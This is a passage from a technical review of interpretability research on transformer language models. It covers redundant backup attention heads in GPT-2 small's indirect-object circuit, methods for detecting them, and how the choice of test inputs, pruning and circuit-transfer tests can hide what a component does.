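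The preprint also proves that measurements on the intact model can miss a fully dormant backup. The proof uses an artificial model whose logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b] · w

where w is a contribution the model needs. The switch q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. As long as q is 1, the term (1 − q)b is zero whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero too. Now add an irrelevant unit with an activation of 1 that doesn't appear in the formula. Its ablation effect and gradient are also zero. No score calculated from a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish the two. Once q is 0, ablating the backup removes all of w, while ablating the irrelevant unit still does nothing.

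### How well the ranking finds the known backups

The preprint scores each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. CoAx reached 0.941. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave 0.603, and ranking them by the best gradient-based score on that model gave 0.665.

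That gradient-based score is a version of AtP*, a method for estimating ablation effects without running every ablation. Plain attribution patching, or AtP, multiplies a head's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. AtP* adds corrections, including GradDrop, which repeats the gradient calculation with a different layer's contribution left out each time. This limits the distortion that occurs when later layers compensate for a head. On the intact model, the AtP* score didn't help much with finding the backups. After the primary heads were removed, it reached 0.779, and the difference between the scores before and after removal reached 0.938. Most of CoAx's advantage therefore comes from comparing the two conditions, and a good gradient estimate does almost as well as actual ablation. Leaving out the higher-order interactions also made little difference, since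 the pairwise ones alone gave 0.927.

An AUC of 0.941 makes the CoAx ranking look better than it is, because only 8 of the 141 heads count as correct. The top eight heads in the ranking include four of the known backups, and the top twenty include about six. Dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them works better on this test, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top twenty. The researchers kept subtraction as the default because it has the exact link to interactions and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

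They also checked whether any sufficiently harmful ablation would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The result therefore depends on which heads are removed. One primary head was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three primary heads lowered it to 0.74.

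More awkwardly, the labels aren't independent of the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the same three heads. A score that closely follows their procedure, the change in each head's direct effect on the logit difference, reaches 0.971. To address this, the researchers built a second reference set from the intact model only, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Of the five heads they found, three were on Wang and colleagues' list and two (11.1 and 11.6) were new. CoAx separated these five from the other heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

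This is better evidence for CoAx, but it also weakens the case that finding backups requires ablation. The second set came entirely from the intact model. Ranking heads only by their attention to the right name gives an AUC of 0.96 for the original eight, and ranking them by how closely their output size varies with that of the primary heads gives 0.93. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only an abstract set of per-unit measurements and a completely dormant backup, while real backups can evidently be detected in the intact model.

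### A 5% drop or an 11% drop

In the CoAx experiment, removing the primary heads lowered the average logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. That is about twice the drop Wang and colleagues reported, although both experiments ablated the same heads in the same model.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, whereas the CoAx experiment used zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output. Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates in both name orders, while the main CoAx test used one template with the indirect object first, as in the sentence about Mary and John. The starting logit difference in the CoAx test was therefore lower, at 2.57 instead of 3.56. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed to the difference in results. In absolute terms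 the two drops are about 0.18 and 0.28 logits, both small next to the 2.52 logits that the primary heads contributed directly in the CoAx experiment.

Removing groups of heads makes the redundancy plain. Without the three primary heads, the logit difference fell by 0.28. Without the eight backups it fell by 0.30. Without all eleven it fell by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is

1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72

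Random groups of the same size showed roughly no interaction. Heads outside the eight backups also compensated for the ablation. The combined direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, while that of the remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. The eight backups therefore account for only about half of the response.

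### Freezing the backups

A head may become more active after an ablation without affecting the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests whether the response matters by removing the primary heads and freezing a group of eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model. The frozen heads still make their normal contribution but can't respond to the ablation. Any further fall in the logit difference is therefore the part of the repair that depended on their response.

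Freezing the eight known backups caused a drop of 0.57 logits, and freezing the top eight heads from the CoAx ranking caused a drop of 0.90. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with large variation between draws. Freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the primary removal, chosen without subtracting their effects before it, caused a drop of only 0.03.

This is good evidence that the response of the known backups matters, but weaker evidence that CoAx picks the right heads, because other selections caused even larger losses. Freezing the top eight heads according to AtP* on the intact model caused a loss of 1.36 logits, although none of them is a known backup. Freezing affects any helpful change, including a negative name mover suppressing the right name less than before. A large loss therefore shows that a group takes part in the repair, but its members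 may not be spare name movers.

The researchers next added the selected heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. Their incompleteness measure is narrower than Wang and colleagues'. Let r be the fall in the logit difference when the primary heads are removed. The measure is the gap between r in the full model and r in the circuit:

D(C) = |r(M) − r(C)|

Without backups, the circuit had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight CoAx heads reduced it to 0.24, slightly better than the 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' complete circuit, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. The cruder selection by effect size after removal had the smallest gap, 0.18, even though it contains only one known backup on average, so a small gap evidently doesn't require the right heads. The measure also involves only one choice of K, the primary heads, so it provides no information about the large gaps that the greedy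 search found.

To compare the selections more directly, the researchers removed the primary heads plus each selected group and compared the result with removing the primary heads plus the known backups. The logit difference was off by 0.99 on average for the CoAx heads, 1.71 for the cruder selection and 1.24 for random heads. Even the CoAx error is large, since removing the primary heads and known backups lowers the average logit difference by only 1.30. CoAx did better on the full distribution over next tokens, where its divergence from the reference was about a third of that for the other two selections.

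### Other tasks and averaged inputs

GPT-2 small has no labelled backups outside IOI, so the researchers used the freezing test as a substitute. They tested four groups of primary heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three prompt templates for each. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with higher growth also tended to carry more of the repair on new prompts. But the average rank correlation was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), which is of little use for predicting what any particular head does. The correlation was +0.20 for name movers and +0.03 for duplicate token heads.

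CoAx was more successful at choosing groups of heads in eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers removed each model's four primary induction heads together with ten others and measured the total loss on repeated text. In every model, the loss was larger when CoAx chose the ten than when they were random, 6.7 times as large on average across model families. With AtP*, which takes no measurements with the primary heads removed, the loss was 6.9 times as large. This test supports the claim that other heads share the primary heads' function, but not the claim that conditional measurement is necessary to find them.

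Another limitation, which matters more for separating backups from specialists, is that growth is an average over prompts. If losing the primary heads makes a head more important when the indirect object comes first and less important when the subject does, the changes can cancel. The main experiment couldn't have detected this, because its one template always puts the indirect object first. The researchers repeated the test with two other sentence forms and got AUCs of 0.93 and 0.92, so the overall ranking is reasonably stable, but they did not report how individual heads behaved on different kinds of prompt. A head that works mainly on text unrelated to IOI would have little effect in either condition and would look irrelevant.

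The growth score also counts any change in the output, helpful or not, including changes unrelated to the choice between the two names. For each of the eight known backups, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Such a small share is partly expected with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but a head could get a high score by becoming more important for other words.

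### AND, OR and additive connections

CoAx needs a researcher to supply the primary heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy without knowing the primary heads. They treat a circuit as a network of connections and classify the connections entering each component by how the component combines them. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately.

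The sorting relies on running the same test in two directions. In noising, the experimenter starts with the normal sentence and replaces one connection's signal with the signal from an altered sentence. In denoising, the experimenter starts with the altered sentence and restores one connection's normal signal. Corrupting one input of an OR gate does nothing because the other input still works, but restoring one input is enough to restore its output. Corrupting one input of an AND gate breaks it, and restoring one isn't enough while the other is still corrupted. Inputs to an ADDER gate have an effect in both directions.

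Most automated methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss OR gates. A greedy method may keep only one of two interchangeable connections, and which one it keeps depends on the order of testing. Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising tests. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDER gates. Running both tests takes roughly twice the computation of running one, but avoids a search over combinations of connections.

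They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. As the labels predict, the second removal added little damage for supposed AND gates, the first removal had little effect for OR gates, and two removals did much more damage than one for ADDER gates. The OR gates also almost always joined heads from the same class in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which makes sense if heads with the same function can replace each other. AND gates tended to join heads from different classes.

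Circuits found with both tests were more complete, meaning that removing them did more damage to the model than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. They also varied less across random seeds. But they did not reproduce the model's behaviour any better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. The labels also depend on matching the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, some ADDER connections will appear only there and be labelled AND.

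Denoising could also miss a backup that becomes active only after the primary heads are damaged. It restores the signal that a head sent in the intact model, and if the head was nearly inactive there because the primary heads were performing the task, there is little to restore. The method is well suited to duplicates, which are active together.

### Interactions hidden in single measurements

The gap between noising and denoising is itself a measure of interaction. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that for any component

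noising effect = denoising effect + interaction with the rest of the model

They measured all three on 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a version containing three unrelated names. Denoising the primary head 9.9 had an effect of +2.58 logits, but the interaction was −2.28, so noising it had an effect of only +0.29. The head that ranked first by one of these two effects ranked twelfth by the other. The four backups that most resemble the primary heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

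Using only denoising doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher would then discard almost all of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. These heads had denoising effects close to zero because the altered sentences contain no repeated name for the circuit to process. Restoring one of them can't help much when the heads it works with are still in the altered state.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that part of the damage from removing the circuit came from the heads left in place, which complicates tests that judge a circuit by that damage. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers it by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the output towards the wrong name, and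 ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

Redundancy with the primary heads might explain the negative interactions of the four backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each head's noising effect again after ablating the primary heads. Head 10.2 behaved like a backup, with its effect growing from +0.05 to +0.31. Denoising alone would have given about +0.12, well below the head's effect after the ablation. The effects of 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 hurt the task in the intact model (−0.36) but helped after the ablation (+0.24).

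However, the effect changed by no more than 0.02 for 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. By this measure, these three of the eight heads are not backups for the primary heads and must interact with other parts of the model. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured direct effects. Noising a head also changes everything after it, so 10.10 and 10.1 could write the name more strongly after the ablation while later components offset the increase. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of effect for these heads under the same conditions. The lack of change is less surprising for 9.0, because the primary heads cannot influence its output.

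## How the choice of inputs hides what a component does

Nearly every result so far about the backup heads is an average over IOI sentences, so it can't show what a head does on other text. A much broader test set might include text that the head does work on, but such text could be too rare to affect the average.

### Inputs missing from the test set

Wang and colleagues could generate as many IOI sentences as they liked from fifteen templates, 100 first names and 20 places and objects. Testing 100,000 of them makes the average very precise. But every sentence involves two people, one of whom gives or says something to the other. A head that matters only in recipes or computer code would have no effect on any of these sentences, however many were tested.

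Even a small change to the templates can bring out new behaviour. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A middle sentence about John had no such effect, so the extra length was not the cause. In the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original templates never contain.

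### Rare inputs in a broad average

Suppose a head contributes 1.5 logits on 2% of inputs and nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 logits, which is less than 1% of the 3.56 baseline on IOI. Wang and colleagues' 2% threshold for backup heads is about 0.07 logits, so this head would not qualify. To qualify, it would have to contribute 1.5 logits on nearly 5% of inputs, or about 3.6 logits on the same 2%.

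A small sample may not contain the relevant inputs at all. If they make up a share p of the data, the chance that n random prompts include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a component matters on a fraction p = 0.02 of inputs, a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 149 prompts. When p is small, that number is roughly 3/p, so inputs that make up 0.1% of the data require about 3,000 prompts.

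One case isn't much use, though, because a single unusual result looks like noise. Even if nothing else varied, this head's effect would have a standard deviation of 0.21 logits across prompts. An average over 100 prompts would then have a standard error of 0.021, almost as large as the average effect of 0.03. More prompts would only bring the estimate closer to 0.03, whereas an average over 100 prompts of the relevant kind would be 1.5.

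It is hard to know which kind of input is relevant to a head. Rushing and Nanda avoided guessing by selecting, for each head, the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They chose the 2% figure themselves and used it for every head, so it is not an estimate of how often heads matter. The method would also be poor at finding the inputs where an S-inhibition head matters, because such a head has little direct effect.

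### Would training produce a spare head?

Wang and colleagues suggested, in a footnote on narrow tests, that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts. If so, the backup heads probably do something outside the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

The argument depends on how training changes a component. In simplified form, each step adjusts its weights θ by

Δθ = −η · E[∂L/∂θ]

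where L is the prediction error on a piece of text, η is the step size and E is the average over a batch of text. If a component's output never affects a prediction, the gradient is zero and the error gives training no direction in which to change the weights. A head that starts with random weights would not learn to copy names this way. The backup heads that can copy names must therefore have affected predictions at some point in training.

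They may no longer do so, however. Several heads might have learned to copy names early in training, after which three became dominant and the others contributed little. The argument gives no reason to expect that training would then dismantle those other heads. Testing this would require repeating the ablations on checkpoints saved during training.

Wang and colleagues proposed that dropout caused the backup heads, but this explanation doesn't fit well with their footnote. If dropout sometimes disabled the primary heads' output during training, a backup would have affected predictions on those occasions, and training could have selected it as a spare. A head selected this way might have no other function on any text.

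The argument also rules out only perfect redundancy. Two heads can support the same answer and each reduce the prediction error, since raising the right word's probability from 90% to 95% is still an improvement. Training would keep both, although removing either one might never change the model's top answer.

A narrower set of inputs doesn't always make a component look more redundant. If no input in a broad set depends on a component, no input in a subset does either. But when effects are averaged, narrowing the set can make a component look more important. For example, a head that contributes 1.5 logits on only 2% of inputs looks redundant when averaged over the full set, but important on that 2%.

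The clearest counterexample to the footnote would be a head whose removal never increases the error on any training text unless other heads have already been removed. This is hard to establish because, even if n independent samples contain no case where the head is needed, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 3/n. For a million tokens, that is about three cases per million, and in practice the rate could be higher because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

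Rushing and Nanda's experiments on The Pile provide the closest available test. They found self-repair there, so redundancy is not confined to narrow tasks, but the repair was usually incomplete, which fits the footnote. One possible exception is head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, whose sizeable direct effects had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later computation may make up for the loss of this head almost completely. Their plot for the head covers 5,000 tokens, so the sample could easily lack inputs that need the head if they occur less than once in 1,700 tokens.

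### What mean ablation leaves in place

The inputs also matter when an experimenter chooses what to replace a component's output with. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts, so it won't show the usefulness of a head that does the same thing on all of them.

Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed that information. They averaged within one template at a time to preserve grammatical information that was not specific to the task.

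| Information a head might write at the final "to" | Average over IOI sentences | Average over three-name sentences from the same template | Average over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name comes next | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| A name occurred twice | Kept | Removed | Mostly removed |
| The next word should be a name | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed |

Under this method, a head that signals "a name comes next" would keep doing so after the ablation. The logit difference wouldn't capture this function either, because such a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" about equally. GPT-2 small gives around half of its probability to words that are neither name, so a head like this could substantially affect the model's prediction and still look irrelevant to IOI.

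Averaging the head's output over ordinary text would remove more of this information, but the average could then be badly out of place in an IOI sentence, and some of the damage would come from that mismatch. No reference set avoids both problems, so a claim that a head is redundant under mean ablation should include both the reference prompts and the test prompts.

### Uneven damage in pruned models

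Pruning can leave a network's average accuracy stable while causing large losses on particular inputs. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes changed by a different amount from overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
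|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 50 classes that differ significantly from the overall change. The 68 classes at 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence, but the 637 at 90% are far more than chance would produce. Some classes did better than the overall change and others did worse, and the losses were larger on average than the gains.

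Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test set. They were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Human reviewers judged that 20% of them had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some had no clear right answer.

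Compressed language models change in a similar way. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested pruning and quantization, which stores weights less precisely. Mild compression of Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its overall accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers became wrong, so other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

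They found an even larger contrast in a test of gender stereotypes. After one form of pruning, the model's overall preference for stereotyped answers fell by 2.2 percentage points, but its preference on sentences about secretaries fell by 53.1 points. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14.1 to 77.7 points, and it comes from a list of the worst-affected subgroups, where extreme values are expected.

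A pruned model can solve more problems in total than the original and still fail on some that the original solved. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLP layers are divided into many "experts", only a few of which run on each token. They removed 80% of the experts and allowed 2,048 attempts at each of 272 mathematics problems. The number of problems solved at least once rose from 226 to 235, because the pruned model solved 23 new ones and lost 14. Some of these gains and losses may be due to differences in grading and lucky successes.

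The number of attempts can also conceal a loss. From the coding problems that the original model had solved on every attempt, Song and Zheng selected the half with the longest original responses. After they removed 30% of the width of the MLP layers, the model succeeded on only 30% of its attempts at these problems. It still solved all 14 of them at least once, so a test that required only one success per problem would have shown no loss.

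### Fragile inputs and specialized parts

Some inputs are easier to disrupt than others, so the inputs that suffer when weights or experts are removed aren't necessarily the ones they specialized in. If the right answer leads by 0.2 logits, a small disturbance anywhere in the model may change the model's answer, whereas a lead of 5 logits can survive much more damage.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested this by damaging models at random. They applied four kinds of random damage, two pruning methods and one quantization method to eight models, and measured the decline on 16 tasks. Since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, they first corrected each score for chance:

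c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

The share of performance that remains after damage, corrected for guessing, is (a − κ)/(a₀ − κ), where a₀ is accuracy before the damage, a is accuracy after it and κ is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a four-option test, a drop from 65% to 55% appears to leave 85% of the original performance (55/65). Guessing would score 25%, so the corrected figure is 75% (30/40).

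They then fitted the corrected scores to

c ≈ exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. When one task has fallen to half its original score, a task with twice the fragility has fallen to a quarter. If compression removed task-specific parts, the order in which tasks failed should have differed from the order under random damage. Instead, the two orders were strongly correlated within each model, with a median of 0.875. Different kinds of random damage agreed about equally well, with a median of 0.904.

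In every model, tasks on which the intact model had a smaller lead for the right answer tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Under random damage, tasks were also typically eight times as fragile when the model had to write its answer twice, separated by a comma, as when it chose between given answers. Most of the extra failures were format errors, and the response often still contained the right answer.

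Facts with rare answers also disappeared first, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that the damage was proportionally greater for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. Wang and Bagci reconcile the two findings by separating the subject's popularity from the answer's, since a question about an obscure person can have a very common answer, such as a nationality. When they tested models on capital cities, the frequency of the capital's name in a large text collection predicted whether the fact survived, even with the country's frequency held constant. The country's frequency did not predict survival once the capital's was held constant.

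They also object that Wu and colleagues did not limit the comparison to facts the intact model knew. This is only partly fair, because Wu and colleagues' count of lost answers includes only those facts and shows the same pattern. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of the layers, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38% to 40% of its other correct answers. The difference between subject and answer is the more convincing explanation.

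These results weaken the link between uneven damage and specialization, but they apply mainly to short answers. On longer tasks such as multi-step reasoning and coding, only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept their place in the order. The methods also spread damage widely through the network, so they were unlikely to isolate a single specialized head.

When whole layers are removed, the measured damage depends on the kind of task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and then trained the model further. The model recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on classification, but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer. Wang and Bagci corrected the study's results for chance, which reduced the gap between the two kinds of task from 27–40 percentage points to 6–25. Guessing therefore explains a good part of the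 gap, but not all of it.

The effect of removing a layer can depend on how the model answers, even when the questions are the same. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed layers one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much when the test compared the probabilities of the given options. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and late layers also reduced performance substantially.

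The same study then removed individual heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. Removing certain heads, which the researchers call reasoning heads, lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by about 60 percentage points. Removing most of the others made little difference. But this experiment used only GSM8K, and the heads are in the model's last layer, so removing them might damage any long written answer.

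*On the Limits of Layer Pruning* compared different tasks after removing the same single layer. Removing some layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and coding but left summarization largely stable, while removing others had little effect. The depth at which the drops occurred varied by model and task. In Llama, removing layers near the middle lowered accuracy on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 even when the researchers checked only the first token of the answer, so the losses in mathematics cannot be explained only by a failure to write long solutions. In Qwen, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in the model's code. These results are better evidence of specialization than an uneven loss after general pruning, because the damage depended on which layer was missing as well as on the difficulty of the task.

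## Comparing circuits found on different groups of inputs

Removing layers or heads one at a time shows where a chosen part matters. A researcher can also start from the inputs by splitting a task into variants, finding a circuit for each separately, and testing whether the circuits can replace each other. If a head in GPT-2 small handles only one of the two name orders in IOI, it should appear in the circuit for that order but not in the other.

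Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made this comparison for four tasks in three models. The tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding, in which the model has to recall what is in a particular box. For example, an entity binding prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what is in box D.

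### Testing a circuit on other inputs

Each prompt has a counterfactual partner that lacks the information needed for the answer. In IOI, for example, an unrelated name replaces the second "John". The procedure is then:

1. On 600 prompts of one variant, estimate how much each connection between components matters. The estimate is a form of attribution patching, applied to the difference between a prompt and its partner. The version Rai and colleagues mainly used, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.
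2. Average the estimates over prompts and keep the top 5% of connections. In GPT-2 small that is about 1,600 out of 32,491.
3. Run this circuit on 200 new prompts of the same variant and on 200 prompts of each variant in the comparison. All other connections carry their counterfactual signals.
4. Compare the scores, and count how many connections the circuits share.

The score is a normalised version of faithfulness:

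f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with counterfactual signals on every connection. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the circuit, the score is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 1 is ideal, and a score of 0 is no better than the empty circuit. Scores can also go above 1 or below 0. Wang and colleagues instead measured faithfulness as a gap in logits, where zero is ideal.

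To test circuit i on variant j, we compare it with the circuit that came from j:

Δ = f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j)

Both scores use the same 200 prompts, so a harder variant doesn't produce a shortfall by itself. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed only when the shortfall was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts, typically about 0.06.

For the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit.

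### One circuit for two tasks

They first tried the method on data that need two different mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one circuit on addition, one on entity binding and one on an equal mixture of the two.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

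Each dedicated circuit is nearly useless on the other's task, yet a single mixed circuit of the same size does well on both. About 28% of the mixed circuit's connections also appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely a merger of the two, but someone who saw only that circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect this. It also beats the dedicated circuit on entity binding, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best 5% of connections.

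A circuit found on mixed inputs often, but not always, includes the mechanisms for both tasks. With a cruder attribution method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. The proportions of the tasks also matter. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score, and at 40% the scores were equal. The mixed circuit could omit a mechanism that serves a much smaller share of the inputs.

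### Circuits for variants of one task

The same problem can arise within a task if the model handles some versions of it differently. For IOI, Rai and colleagues varied the name order, used the passive, added a third person, inserted a filler sentence about the indirect object, and replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Across all four tasks, they built 32 variants and compared the 136 usable pairs that differ in one respect.

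| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, since neither circuit explains the model's behaviour on the other variant. Three of the four IOI cases compare names with letters, where the circuits failed to transfer in every model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit 0.73. However, the letter variant changes more than the vocabulary, because the word "Person" comes before every letter and also ends the prompt. Heads that continue repeated passages can therefore match the last word to its earlier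 occurrences, a match that ordinary IOI sentences don't offer. The fourth IOI case, in Llama, pairs the three-person sentences with the filler sentences.

Transfer in one direction is much more common and harder to interpret. One circuit may contain everything the other has and more, or the two may overlap partly. The two name orders in GPT-2 small are an example:

| Circuit found on | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA | Score on both orders pooled |
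|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The BABA circuit does almost as well on ABBA sentences as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit falls well short on BABA sentences. This could mean that BABA sentences need additional components, or that the search did badly on ABBA, where the circuit it found recovers only 59% of the model's behaviour. The circuit found on three-person sentences is also a weak benchmark, since it scored 0.56 on those sentences while the BABA circuit scored 0.68.

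A slower method that ablates each connection directly gives a better ABBA circuit, which scores 0.87 on ABBA. That circuit still scores only 0.54 on BABA, while the BABA circuit scores 0.94 on BABA and 0.93 on ABBA. So the asymmetry between the two orders in GPT-2 small is probably real, though it is much smaller in the larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all four combinations of circuit and name order score between 0.86 and 0.96.

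Another problem with the criterion for failure is that it only penalises scores that are too low. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, which means it produced almost twice the full model's effect. The criterion counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit is a poor description of what the model does.

### Why a good average doesn't cover every subset

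A study that reports only a pooled score can miss a circuit's failure on one of the two name orders. In the last row of the name-order table, the circuit found on both orders scores 0.73 on the pooled sentences but only 0.40 on ABBA. With direct ablation, those scores are 0.94 and 0.57.

To see how this can happen, let g(x) be the difference between the full model and the empty circuit on input x, and c(x) the same difference for the circuit. The score on a set D is then Σc(x)/Σg(x). If we divide D into subsets D₁, D₂ and so on, this equals

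f(D) = Σₖ wₖ · f(Dₖ), with wₖ = Σ g(x) over Dₖ / Σ g(x) over D

If c(x) = g(x) on every input, the score is 1 on every subset. But a score of 1 on the whole set doesn't guarantee a score of 1 on every subset, because a subset with a score of 1.4 can offset one of equal weight with a score of 0.6.

The weights depend on the number of inputs and on how much the model's behaviour differs from the empty circuit's. For the pooled circuit in GPT-2 small, the scores of 0.40, 0.76 and 0.73 imply that ABBA sentences had a weight of about (0.76 − 0.73)/(0.76 − 0.40) = 8%. This figure is rough because the scores are rounded and come from limited samples. Either the pool contained few ABBA sentences, or g(x) was much smaller on them.

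Averaging the absolute error |c(x) − g(x)| prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. It also limits the error on subsets: if the average is ε on the whole set, it is at most ε/p on a subset that makes up a share p of the inputs. An average error of 0.1 logits therefore allows an average of at most 0.2 on half of the inputs, but up to 5 on 2% of them. A close match on the whole set rules out a large average error on large subsets, but not on small ones.

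It may seem natural to go all the way down and score the circuit on each input separately. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, explain why this produces alarming numbers. Their per-input measure is

U(x) = |1 − c(x)/g(x)|

and it becomes very large when g(x) is close to zero. Suppose the full model's effect on one input is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10. The difference is only 0.08, but U is 4. On another input the model's effect is 3.0 and the circuit's is 2.4, which is a much larger error of 0.6, yet U is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme scores tend to occur where the model's own effect is small, and they consider most of this variation harmless.

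The same thing can happen with a whole variant. When Rai and colleagues labelled the boxes in the entity-binding task by colour, the empty circuit in Qwen scored almost the same as the full model. A circuit from another variant scored 2.49, and resampling the test prompts could move the native circuit's score by more than 1, so they excluded the pair. Reporting the error in logits next to the ratio would make such cases easy to recognise.

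### IOI sentences that repeat both names

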